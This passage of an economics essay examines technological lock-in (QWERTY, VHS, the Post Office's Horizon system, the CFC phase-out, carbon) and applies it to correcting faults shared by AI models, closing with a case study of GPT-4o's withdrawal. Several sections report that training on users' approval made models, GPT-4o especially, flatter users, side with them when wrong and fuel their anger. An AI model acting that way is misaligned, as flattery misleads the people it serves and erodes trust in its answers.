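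Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy study so hard to obtain that they doubted whether the people who cited it had read it. They eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. In the study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests, by itself, cut the measured QWERTY gain almost in half. They also found a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout and was then a Navy officer, had run the experiment himself.

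In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, ran a more careful test under Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak layout as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. The QWERTY typists improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters reply that Strong had a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the test. But two later studies found retraining about as slow as Strong did. After roughly 100 hours, typists in one were 2.6 percent faster than they had been on QWERTY, and those in the other had not quite regained their old speed.

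Puffert reports in *Path Dependence* that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. At 4 percent, a typist who spent 100 hours retraining would have to type for 2,500 hours to recover that time. That is more than a year of full-time typing, whereas David had cited ten days. Few employers would have made the investment, and it's hard to say they were wrong not to.

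Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful in explaining how QWERTY won. They showed that manufacturers competed hard, and that typists on other keyboards won speed contests and set records. They inferred from this that QWERTY prevailed because no rival was better. Puffert points out that they never answered David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

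David may therefore be right about how the standard arose, even though he greatly overstated its harm. QWERTY is good evidence that learned skills can keep a standard in use for more than a century. But nobody has shown that the layout does much harm, so it is poor evidence that learned skills can keep a seriously harmful standard in use.

### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when somebody starts parting their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know and later find that another choice would have been better. In the third, a better outcome is or was feasible, somebody knew of it or could have found out, and the benefits exceeded all the costs, including the cost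 of arranging the change, but the change did not happen.

Liebowitz and Margolis call only this last kind of error remediable, and count only remediable errors as market failures. They expect such errors to be rare because people can profit from fixing them. In Arthur's second example, an owner of technology B could sell it to early adopters at a loss and recover the money from later ones. B creates more value than A in the long run, so its owner could afford to outbid A's owner. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owned either technology.

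Their main example is the home video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 with one-hour tapes. The rival VHS format reached American shops two years later with a four-hour machine, and within months it was outselling Betamax. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Buyers had good reason to want the same format as their neighbours, since they could then swap tapes, but Betamax still lost its early lead.

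Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that would stay with an inferior product over time and found none. They concluded that the danger of lock-in existed mostly in the minds of theorists.

Defenders of path dependence answered that they had never claimed most of these errors could be remedied. Puffert says that their cases typically involve people who could not have known which technology would prove better, and that David and Arthur used "lock-in" for outcomes that nobody could remedy. He adds that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses. That omission is serious, because a change may matter greatly to the people it would help even if it adds little to total wealth.

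### Harm that falls on outsiders or stays hidden

VHS won because buyers could see for themselves that its tapes held longer recordings, and they were the ones who benefited. Users would not be able to see many of the faults in AI systems for themselves, and the benefits of fixing those faults would go to other people.

Suppose an insurer uses a system that wrongly rejects claims. The errors cost a million customers an average of 10 dollars a year each, or 10 million dollars in total. Fixing them would cost the insurer 5 million dollars, which is as much as the customers lose in six months. But no customer will campaign to save 10 dollars a year, and the insurer gains nothing from the fix.

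The definition of a remediable error covers this case because Liebowitz and Margolis count the benefits to everyone, but they also count the cost of bringing a million people together. If that cost exceeds the benefit and no cheaper arrangement exists, they would say that leaving the fault in place is efficient. If a regulator could order the correction at little expense, the same fault would be a remediable error. Whether an error is remediable therefore depends partly on a society's institutions. Their prediction that remediable errors will be rare is weaker here because it assumes that the people who would benefit can pay for the change. Often they can't, as with much of the harm from fossil fuels.

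The test works even less well when a system scores well on a proxy and the harm is hidden. If nobody could reasonably have known about the harm, Liebowitz and Margolis would classify the case as second-degree, which is regrettable but not inefficient. If the harm came to light after ten years, when replacing the system would cost more than the remaining harm, they would say that keeping the system is efficient. The fault would never have counted as a remediable error, even though people had suffered from it the whole time.

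Liebowitz and Margolis allow for information that somebody could have obtained, so failing to carry out a cheap audit might count as an avoidable error. They are wary of such claims because nobody can know what people would have learned by spending their research money differently. This worry seems less serious for an audit of an existing system, because people can estimate the audit's cost and likely findings from similar audits.

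Economists usually judge how much a product benefits people by what they choose and what they will pay, and with flattery that measure is part of the problem. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering answers, so the flattering model counts as the better product. Competition can correct errors that customers dislike, but here it favors models that win users' approval, and training for that approval caused the flattery.

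### When a correction stops being worth its cost

According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users will keep an old technology unless the gain from the new one, discounted to its present value, exceeds the cost of switching. Discounting means counting a future gain as worth less than the same gain today. At a rate of 5 percent a year, a million dollars received in a year is worth about 952,000 dollars now.

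A fault that does a constant harm $h$ every year, for ever, has a present value of $h/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. If the harm is 1 million dollars a year and the rate is 5 percent, this comes to

$$\frac{1\text{ million}}{0.05} = 20\text{ million}.$$

It is therefore worth spending up to 20 million to remove the fault. Suppose switching would cost 5 million today, and the cost grows by 30 percent a year as staff build more of their work around the system. It reaches 20 million when

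$$5 \times 1.3^{\,t} = 20, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 1.3} \approx 5.3 \text{ years}.$$

Correcting the fault today would bring a net gain of 15 million. In six years the correction would cost about 24 million and bring a net loss, even though the fault would still be doing the same harm.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the harm stays constant. More use of a system usually increases both the harm from its faults and the cost of leaving. Suppose the harm also grows by 30 percent a year. Even if managers value each year's harm as though it would not grow further, the benefit of correction is always four times its cost, so correction remains worthwhile. Entrenchment makes correction uneconomic only if the switching cost grows faster than the harm. This could happen if staff forget how to work without the system, or if other software comes to depend on it, while the number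 of people the system harms stays about the same.

The other assumptions also make a large difference:

| Change to the example | When correction stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | After 5.3 years |
| Switching cost grows 10% a year | After 14.5 years |
| Discount rate is 10% | After 2.6 years |
| Discount rate is 2% | After 8.8 years |
| Harm grows 10% a year | After 8.3 years |
| Harm grows 30% a year | Never |
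| The organisation bears only a fifth of the harm | Already not worthwhile to the organisation |

In the last case the organisation values the correction at 4 million, less than the 5 million it would cost today. Making the organisation pay for all the harm, for example through legal liability, would immediately make the correction worthwhile again. Lower switching costs can do the same. If a correction costs 30 million today and the cost falls by 10 percent a year, it becomes worthwhile in just under four years.

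The two sides of the QWERTY dispute would largely agree about how people behave once the window has closed, but they would disagree about what to call it. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with the old technology as inefficient, while Liebowitz and Margolis would call it efficient because switching has a real cost. Under either description, a fault could last indefinitely.

### Why users may not move together

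The switching rule assumes that one organisation decides, but most widely used technologies have many users. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the research, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) distinguish two ways these users can become stuck.

One source of lock-in is a cost that each customer faces alone, such as retraining staff or moving records to a new supplier. The Pentagon faced such costs when it replaced Claude in 2026. Suppliers often attract customers with low prices and charge more once leaving has become difficult. In simple models this does little harm, because competition for new customers makes suppliers pass on their later profits through low initial prices. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse in practice, and they favour policies that make products compatible. Compatibility would make it cheaper to switch vendors, but not to correct a failure shared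 by all approval-trained AI.

Lock-in can also arise because users want to match one another, as it did with railways. The engineer George Stephenson built early lines with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he was used to that width from coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert writes that engineers have usually favoured a wider track, but a railway that changed on its own could no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. More than half of the world's railways still use Stephenson's width.

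Suppose 100 firms use a faulty system, and replacing it would cost each of them 3 million dollars. The new system is useful only for dealing with other firms that have it, and each such firm adds 50,000 dollars to its value. A firm that switches alone spends 3 million and gains nothing. If all 100 switch, each receives 4.95 million in benefits for the 3 million it spent, and together they are 195 million better off. But a firm will switch only if it expects more than 60 others to do so, so they all keep the faulty system as long as each expects the rest to keep it.

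Firms in this position need only a believable agreement to switch, because once enough of them have moved, the rest will want to follow. An industry body could set a common standard, or each firm could sign a contract to switch on condition that 61 others do. Farrell and Klemperer regard such contracts as promising in theory but find that people seldom use them. Firms find it harder to agree when they prefer different replacements, perhaps because each has a history with a different supplier. Users can also abandon an old technology too readily, and economists have not settled whether this is more common than keeping one too long.

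An agreement is not enough if most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that each firm's switch still costs 3 million but now brings 1 million to the firm and 4 million to the public, whatever the other firms do. If all 100 switch, they spend 300 million and produce benefits of 500 million, a net gain of 200 million. But each firm loses 2 million by switching. A firm that signed an agreement would have a reason to break it, and a firm that kept it would be at a disadvantage against any competitor that never signed. The change will not happen unless somebody compels the firms to switch or pays each of them at least 2 million.

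## Two older technologies after their harm was known: Horizon and CFCs

Governments used compulsion and payment to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays and turned out to destroy the ozone layer. They agreed on the first worldwide limits in 1987, and by 2010 almost all production had stopped. The British Post Office has found it much harder to get rid of Horizon, its branch accounting software. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, but the branches still depend on it in late 2026.

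Clarke wanted to see cases where lock-in did not happen, and CFCs are a good one. Neither Horizon nor CFCs involved approval training, and neither could prevent its own removal, so they show what switching costs alone can do once people know about a fault.

### What Horizon did to sub-postmasters

Sub-postmasters run Post Office branches under contract. Every four or five weeks they compare the cash and stock in the branch with the amounts Horizon calculates from its record of transactions. Suppose a customer pays in £1,000 and a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. Horizon's cash figure is then £1,000 higher than the cash in the branch, and the sub-postmaster appears to have lost or stolen the difference.

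The Post Office blamed such shortfalls on carelessness or crime and held sub-postmasters responsible. Hundreds faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87 percent of claims for redress, and that sub-postmasters whom the Post Office had wrongly prosecuted had until the following summer to apply.

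The Post Office's own *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* sets out the findings of the judge, Peter Fraser. The version of Horizon in use until 2010 "was not remotely robust", and software errors had caused shortfalls. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied and ran the system, could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and had probably used this kind of access about once a day over the system's life. Sub-postmasters who disputed a figure could not record this in Horizon and had to telephone a helpline. The Post Office could obtain a record of every key pressed in a branch, but sub-postmasters could not.

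Fraser also found that the version in use by 2019 was far more robust than its predecessors, partly because the Post Office had been finding and fixing errors since about 2017. Lawyers advising on an appeal called this the "one positive finding" (*Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment*, 2019). By the time a court recognised the failure, engineers had already repaired much of it without replacing the system. Horizon's survival since 2019 is therefore weak evidence that people will leave a serious known fault unrepaired, but much better evidence of how long an organisation can take to replace a system it wants to replace. In November 2025 the Post Office told The Independent that it was committed to getting off Horizon as soon as possible.

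### Why the branches could not trade without it

Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, explained why Horizon became so complicated. A customer might buy stamps, pay a gas bill and tax a car in one visit. Horizon has to process each transaction at the counter, keep the branch's accounts, and settle with the company or government department providing each service. The Post Office has hundreds of these clients, and many need their own software. The designers originally planned Horizon partly to pay welfare benefits, but the welfare department withdrew, and the Post Office kept adding other services to what remained.

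In July 2025, when the Post Office invited bids to take over Horizon, the system was processing every customer transaction in 11,500 branches. Switching it off would have closed the counters, because the Post Office had very little to fall back on. Before Horizon, branches could keep their accounts in other ways, but they offered fewer services then, and staff cannot check a customer's bank balance with a pen and a ledger.

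### Five extensions of one contract

The Post Office signed its agreement with Fujitsu in July 1999, and at the time of the judgment it was due to expire in March 2023. The Post Office has since published notices of five extensions:

| Notice | What the Post Office extended | New end date | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Horizon services, except data centres and central network | March 2024, with an option for one more year | £42.5 million |
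| April 2023 | Data centres and central network | March 2024 | £16.5 million |
| November 2023 | Data centres and central network, with refurbishment | March 2025 | About £36 million |
| March 2025 | Horizon services, with upgrades | March 2026 | £63 million |
| November 2025 | Horizon services, with upgrades | March 2027 | £41 million |

Together they come to about £200 million. The Post Office gave much the same reasons each time. *IT services* (2021), the first of the notices, described Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and written in outdated versions of programming languages. It also said that a new contractor might not acquire all of Fujitsu's knowledge, and that the Post Office would have to pay two suppliers during the handover.

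The Post Office also argued in 2021 that it should not change contractor for only two or three years, because it would then have to change again when the replacement system arrived. This is reasonable if the replacement is close. Suppose a new contractor would cost £50 million to bring in and would then save £15 million a year. The change would lose £20 million overall if the replacement arrived after two years, but save £40 million if it arrived after six. An organisation that always expects to leave in two years can turn down the change every time, and after six years it has missed out on that £40 million.

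Attempts to leave sometimes led to more spending on the old system. In 2021 the Post Office planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to a cloud provider by March 2023. Its *Extension of Horizon Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) reports that the move ran into technical problems that the Post Office could not afford to overcome, so it went back to Fujitsu's data centres. Its *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services* (2023) reports that seven months later the Post Office was paying to refurbish those data centres so that they would last until the replacement was ready.

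British procurement rules did little to make the Post Office change supplier. A public body may extend a contract without inviting competitors if changing supplier would be impractical and the extra price is no more than half the contract's original value. The Post Office compared each extension separately with the original £846.7 million. Its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (November 2025) puts the latest extension at 4.8 percent of that value, far below the limit. The same notice gives the contract's total value as £2.479 billion, almost three times the original, though that total allows for price changes and inflation. Several small extensions can therefore each pass the test, even if a single extension for the same total might fail it.

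The contract obliged Fujitsu to support the Post Office in prosecutions. The Post Office removed that obligation only with the extension it agreed in November 2024, nearly five years after the judgment. It announced the change in March 2025, in an earlier notice also titled *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). Removing such a clause requires no new software, so switching costs can hardly explain the delay.

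### The replacement that did not arrive

The Post Office first tried to build its own successor to Horizon, called New Branch IT (NBIT). Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that the budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion and that the project fell as much as five years behind schedule. Government specialists who reviewed the project rated it "currently unachievable". The Post Office discussed a new approach with board members in November 2024. In reply to a freedom of information request, it confirmed that it took the final decision on 21 January 2025.

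These figures show how the switching rule from the economics of lock-in can favour keeping an old system. At £41 million a year, £1.1 billion would pay for nearly 27 years of extensions. The comparison is rough, because the extension price leaves out Horizon's other running costs, and an ageing system will probably become more expensive to maintain. But a manager who looked only at the next few years' bills would have had little reason to finish NBIT.

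Fujitsu does not seem to have been stopping the Post Office from leaving. In July 2024, nine months before the contract was due to end, the head of its Post Office account complained about the lack of preparation for the handover. In *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*, Walton (2024) pressed the Post Office to appoint a manager for the exit and said it was "instead focussed on seeking to secure an extension". Fujitsu was under investigation by a public inquiry and had good reason to look eager to leave. Even so, the letter suggests that a customer can remain dependent on a supplier that is asking it to go.

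The Post Office now plans to replace Horizon's supplier before it replaces Horizon. In June 2026, the consulting firm Accenture signed a contract to take over the existing system and build the central part of its successor. In August, the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* announced contracts with OneView Commerce for new counter software and with Escher for a component that sets up individual transactions. Escher says it has supplied more than 30 postal organisations. The Post Office had maintained that no product on the market met all its needs without major adaptation. That may well be true, but suitable parts evidently existed, so some of the delay came from the decision to build NBIT in-house rather than from dependence on Horizon.

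By November 2026 the Post Office had agreed dates for a handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027. According to a Mirror headline listed in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million of public money. If the handover happens on time, replacing the vendor will have taken about seven and a half years from the judgment. Horizon itself will stay in use after that. The Post Office intends to introduce the new counter software in phases and had set no dates for it by August. In its invitation to bidders, it expected the takeover contract to run until mid-2031.

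The Post Office may also end up dependent on the new supplier. In February 2026 it gave Accenture a separate contract for other systems without competition, saying that only Accenture could prepare them for another supplier while keeping them running safely.

In some respects Horizon should have been easy to replace. A single organisation made the decision, the public was furious, the supplier was apparently willing to leave, and nobody had to wait for competitors to move first. Even so, it has taken most of a decade just to choose its successors. The Post Office has always had a possible remedy, so the correction is slow and expensive but not impossible.

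### How governments removed CFCs

CFCs came into use around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. They don't burn, are barely toxic, and react with almost nothing near the ground. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, insulating foam and car air conditioners, and to clean circuit boards.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom can then destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

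$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their Halley station had thinned by about a third. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They signed before researchers had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

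They then tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In 1990 they changed the target from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996 for richer countries. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. World consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to roughly a tenth of that by 2001. A few exemptions, mainly for asthma inhalers, lasted into the 2010s.

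This was a class-wide correction, since every supplier's CFCs did the same damage.

### Why the correction was possible

The harm from CFCs was measurable. The New York police could improve their crime figures by changing how they reported crimes, but a government that hid its CFC production could not change the readings at monitoring stations around the world. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

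The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few other chemical firms made most of the rest, so governments could regulate these producers without inspecting every factory, garage and kitchen that used CFCs. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to lose them, and it could hope to sell more expensive replacements to the same customers.

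Those replacements did not all exist when negotiations began. DuPont had cut back its research on them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. After the treaty, aerosol makers switched to cheap hydrocarbon gases or simple pumps, and car makers adopted a refrigerant without chlorine. Electronics firms, which had considered CFC solvents essential, turned to water-based cleaning, solvents made from citrus peel, and soldering methods that made cleaning unnecessary. The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving about $4 million.

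Americans owned well over 100 billion dollars' worth of machines that relied on CFCs, but this equipment was less of an obstacle to phasing out the chemicals than its value suggests. The treaty restricted the production of CFCs but let people keep their machines, so a family could use its old refrigerator until it wore out and then buy one that didn't need CFCs.

The United States, the largest economy in the negotiations, stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not have the usual reason to wait for others. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring it benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the country acted alone, the benefits would still be about 1.4 trillion. Estimates that cover so many decades are uncertain, but even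 if the estimated benefit of acting alone were fifty times too high, the actual benefit would exceed the cost.

Other countries had a reason to stay out of the treaty, since a country without limits could sell CFCs to everyone else. The treaty's members removed this advantage by banning imports of CFCs from non-members, then exports to them, and later imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders. This worked like Arthur's model in reverse, because the more countries joined, the more reason the rest had to give up CFCs.

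Poorer countries objected that they had done little of the damage and could not afford the new equipment. In 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to pay the additional cost of complying, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. The fund has since spent billions of dollars. For example, it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. Without this money, the trade bans might have punished countries that could not comply instead of persuading them to do so.

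CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around 2066. Many of the replacement refrigerants also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. They could use the same treaty and fund, so this second correction started from a much better position than the first.

### Carbon lock-in, where most of these conditions were missing

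Fossil fuels are a harder case because far more of the economy depends on them. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become locked into them as technologies and institutions grew together. Cars need roads, refineries and filling stations. Governments set up highway departments to build the roads and often funded them with fuel taxes, so more driving paid for more roads. Universities trained engineers for the existing industries, and workers and motorists organised to defend them. Electricity grew in a similar way. Regulators let power companies earn a return on their investments, and the companies built larger plants. Prices fell and people used more electricity, which justified more plants.

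Unruh called the result a techno-institutional complex. It can keep out alternatives even when people know about the harm and have affordable ways to reduce it. David's typists in principle needed only their employers' permission to change keyboards, but a driver in 2000 could not switch from petrol without a new car, new fuelling stations and probably new laws. Unruh considered this kind of lock-in persistent but not permanent.

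Few of the conditions that helped with CFCs were present for carbon dioxide. Scientists could measure it in the air just as accurately, but much of the harm was decades away and would fall on people in other countries. Fossil fuels provided most of the world's energy, the substitutes were expensive, and the companies that sold fossil fuels had no other product of comparable value. A country that cut its emissions alone would bear the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for richer countries but did not ban trade with those that stayed out, and the United States never ratified it.

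The price of substitutes has since changed more than anything else on this list. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from large new solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010, and electricity from new onshore wind farms about 70 percent less. It found that 91 percent of the renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have. Governments, above all Germany's, paid for much of the early demand, and mass production in China then lowered prices. This fits Arthur's conclusion about large subsidies to an excluded technology.

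Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and in the first half of 2025 renewables generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time. But fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of all energy, and carbon dioxide emissions from burning them keep reaching record levels. One reason is that new solar plants have to compete with existing plants. If solar power costs 4 cents a unit and an existing coal plant's fuel and upkeep cost 3 cents, the owner will keep running the coal plant, even though a new one at 7 cents a unit would not be worth building. When a cheaper substitute appears, people stop building the old technology long before they scrap what they already have.

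### What separated the system that stayed from the chemicals that went

CFCs were phased out while Horizon is still in use, and the amount of dependence doesn't explain the difference. CFCs were in hundreds of millions of homes and cars, while Horizon serves a single organisation. Willingness to change doesn't explain it either, since the chemical industry fought limits on CFCs for more than ten years and the Post Office says it wants to stop using Horizon.

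A better explanation is that people could remove CFCs one use at a time. Aerosol makers changed in the 1970s without waiting for a new refrigerant, and a failure in one industry did not delay the others. Horizon combines five systems that share the same accounts, and NBIT was supposed to replace them all. When NBIT fell behind schedule, the Post Office had to keep all of Horizon.

Governments could also enforce a deadline on the companies that made CFCs. They brought the final date forward from 2000 to 1996, while the end of Fujitsu's contract slipped from 2023 to 2024, 2025, 2026 and then 2027. The Post Office set each of those dates itself and could postpone it whenever the work was late. A chemical company that missed the 1996 date would have been breaking the law in its main markets, so it had a strong reason to have a substitute ready.

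If Horizon had faced a firm deadline with no replacement ready, the branches would have closed. The ozone treaty reduced this kind of risk by exempting uses such as asthma inhalers until substitutes existed, and its members had to approve each exemption. The Post Office needed no such approval and only had to publish a notice.

The leading AI models come from a small number of companies, as CFCs did, so governments would not have to regulate every user to correct a fault the models share. But DuPont's customers did not care which gas kept their food cold and lost almost nothing when it changed, whereas users who prefer a flattering model would notice at once if it stopped flattering them.

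## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model that users had grown attached to

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users loved the model for its warmth, and it tended to flatter them. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, brought it back within days because users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The flattery that needed correcting had probably helped to create users' attachment, so those who wanted to keep the model were partly defending that flaw.

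### How users' ratings made the model more flattering

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone.

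Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

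By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, started to restore the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. Switching back was easy because the earlier version was ready to use and the update had been available to all users for only about four days, so few people can have come to depend on it.

The rollback removed only the flattery that the update had added. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update, and easily found quarrels in which it sided with a user who was in the wrong. This milder fault had been in the model much longer, and people had had time to get used to it.

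### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day, without warning. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users complained that their work had been disrupted, and others that they had lost something like a friend. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

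GPT-4o came back as an option for paying users, but OpenAI soon limited which conversations it handled. On 2 September the company announced that ChatGPT could pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI could now keep GPT-4o available for most conversations without using it for those in which a bad answer might do the most harm.

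On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) gave users two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had the improvements its supporters had asked for. The announcement covered several other old models and did not mention flattery or safety as a reason. OpenAI may therefore have been simplifying its product as much as correcting a fault. But Wu quotes a post from November 2025 in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

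Wu counted even more protest posts in February than in August, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but in August 2026 it still listed the model on the separate service that software developers use to build products. The newest fixed version listed there was from November 2024, the version Cheng and colleagues had used to generate the flattering replies for their study.

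### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest. Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers read all of them. About 13 percent of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work. One user called it a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and 6 percent expressed both. Some users had named their companion and did not believe it could exist on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

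These percentages describe committed protesters. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and everyone had chosen to use a protest hashtag. People also write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. We cannot tell from these posts how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had become attached to GPT-4o.

The mix of complaints also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The sample is small and comes almost entirely from X, but the gap is wide enough that a study of only English posts could easily understate attachment elsewhere.

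Wu, an independent researcher, followed the movement for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu defined categories and had GPT-4o mini sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to sort, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

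| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Wu has so far checked how the reasons were sorted on only 200 posts. One human researcher's labels agreed moderately well with the majority label from five AI models, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

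Both studies found that few protesters talked about moving to another company's model. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3 percent of the posts Wu sorted. Lai suggests that people who thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o could not move it elsewhere, so they could only press OpenAI to bring the model back.

Some of the anger in August was about how OpenAI removed the model. In Lai's sample, 28 percent of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. A company could reduce this anger by giving notice and letting people use both models for a while. These steps would not remove the grief, and the February protest was larger even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice.

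### The users' case for keeping it

Many protesters said GPT-4o had helped them. One Reddit user wrote, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complicated work, and said they had paid for a choice of models. They also resented the suggestion that they were addicted or deluded. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, about 13 percent objected to such portrayals.

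Users were right that the newer models behaved differently. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist designed 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a user who has panic attacks. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o was the best of the three at avoiding harmful advice and leaving matters to professionals where it should, averaging 9.70 to GPT-5-mini's 9.28. The gap was much wider in the conversation about panic attacks, where GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. A user who felt that GPT-4o listened while its successor kept telling them what to do may well have noticed a real difference.

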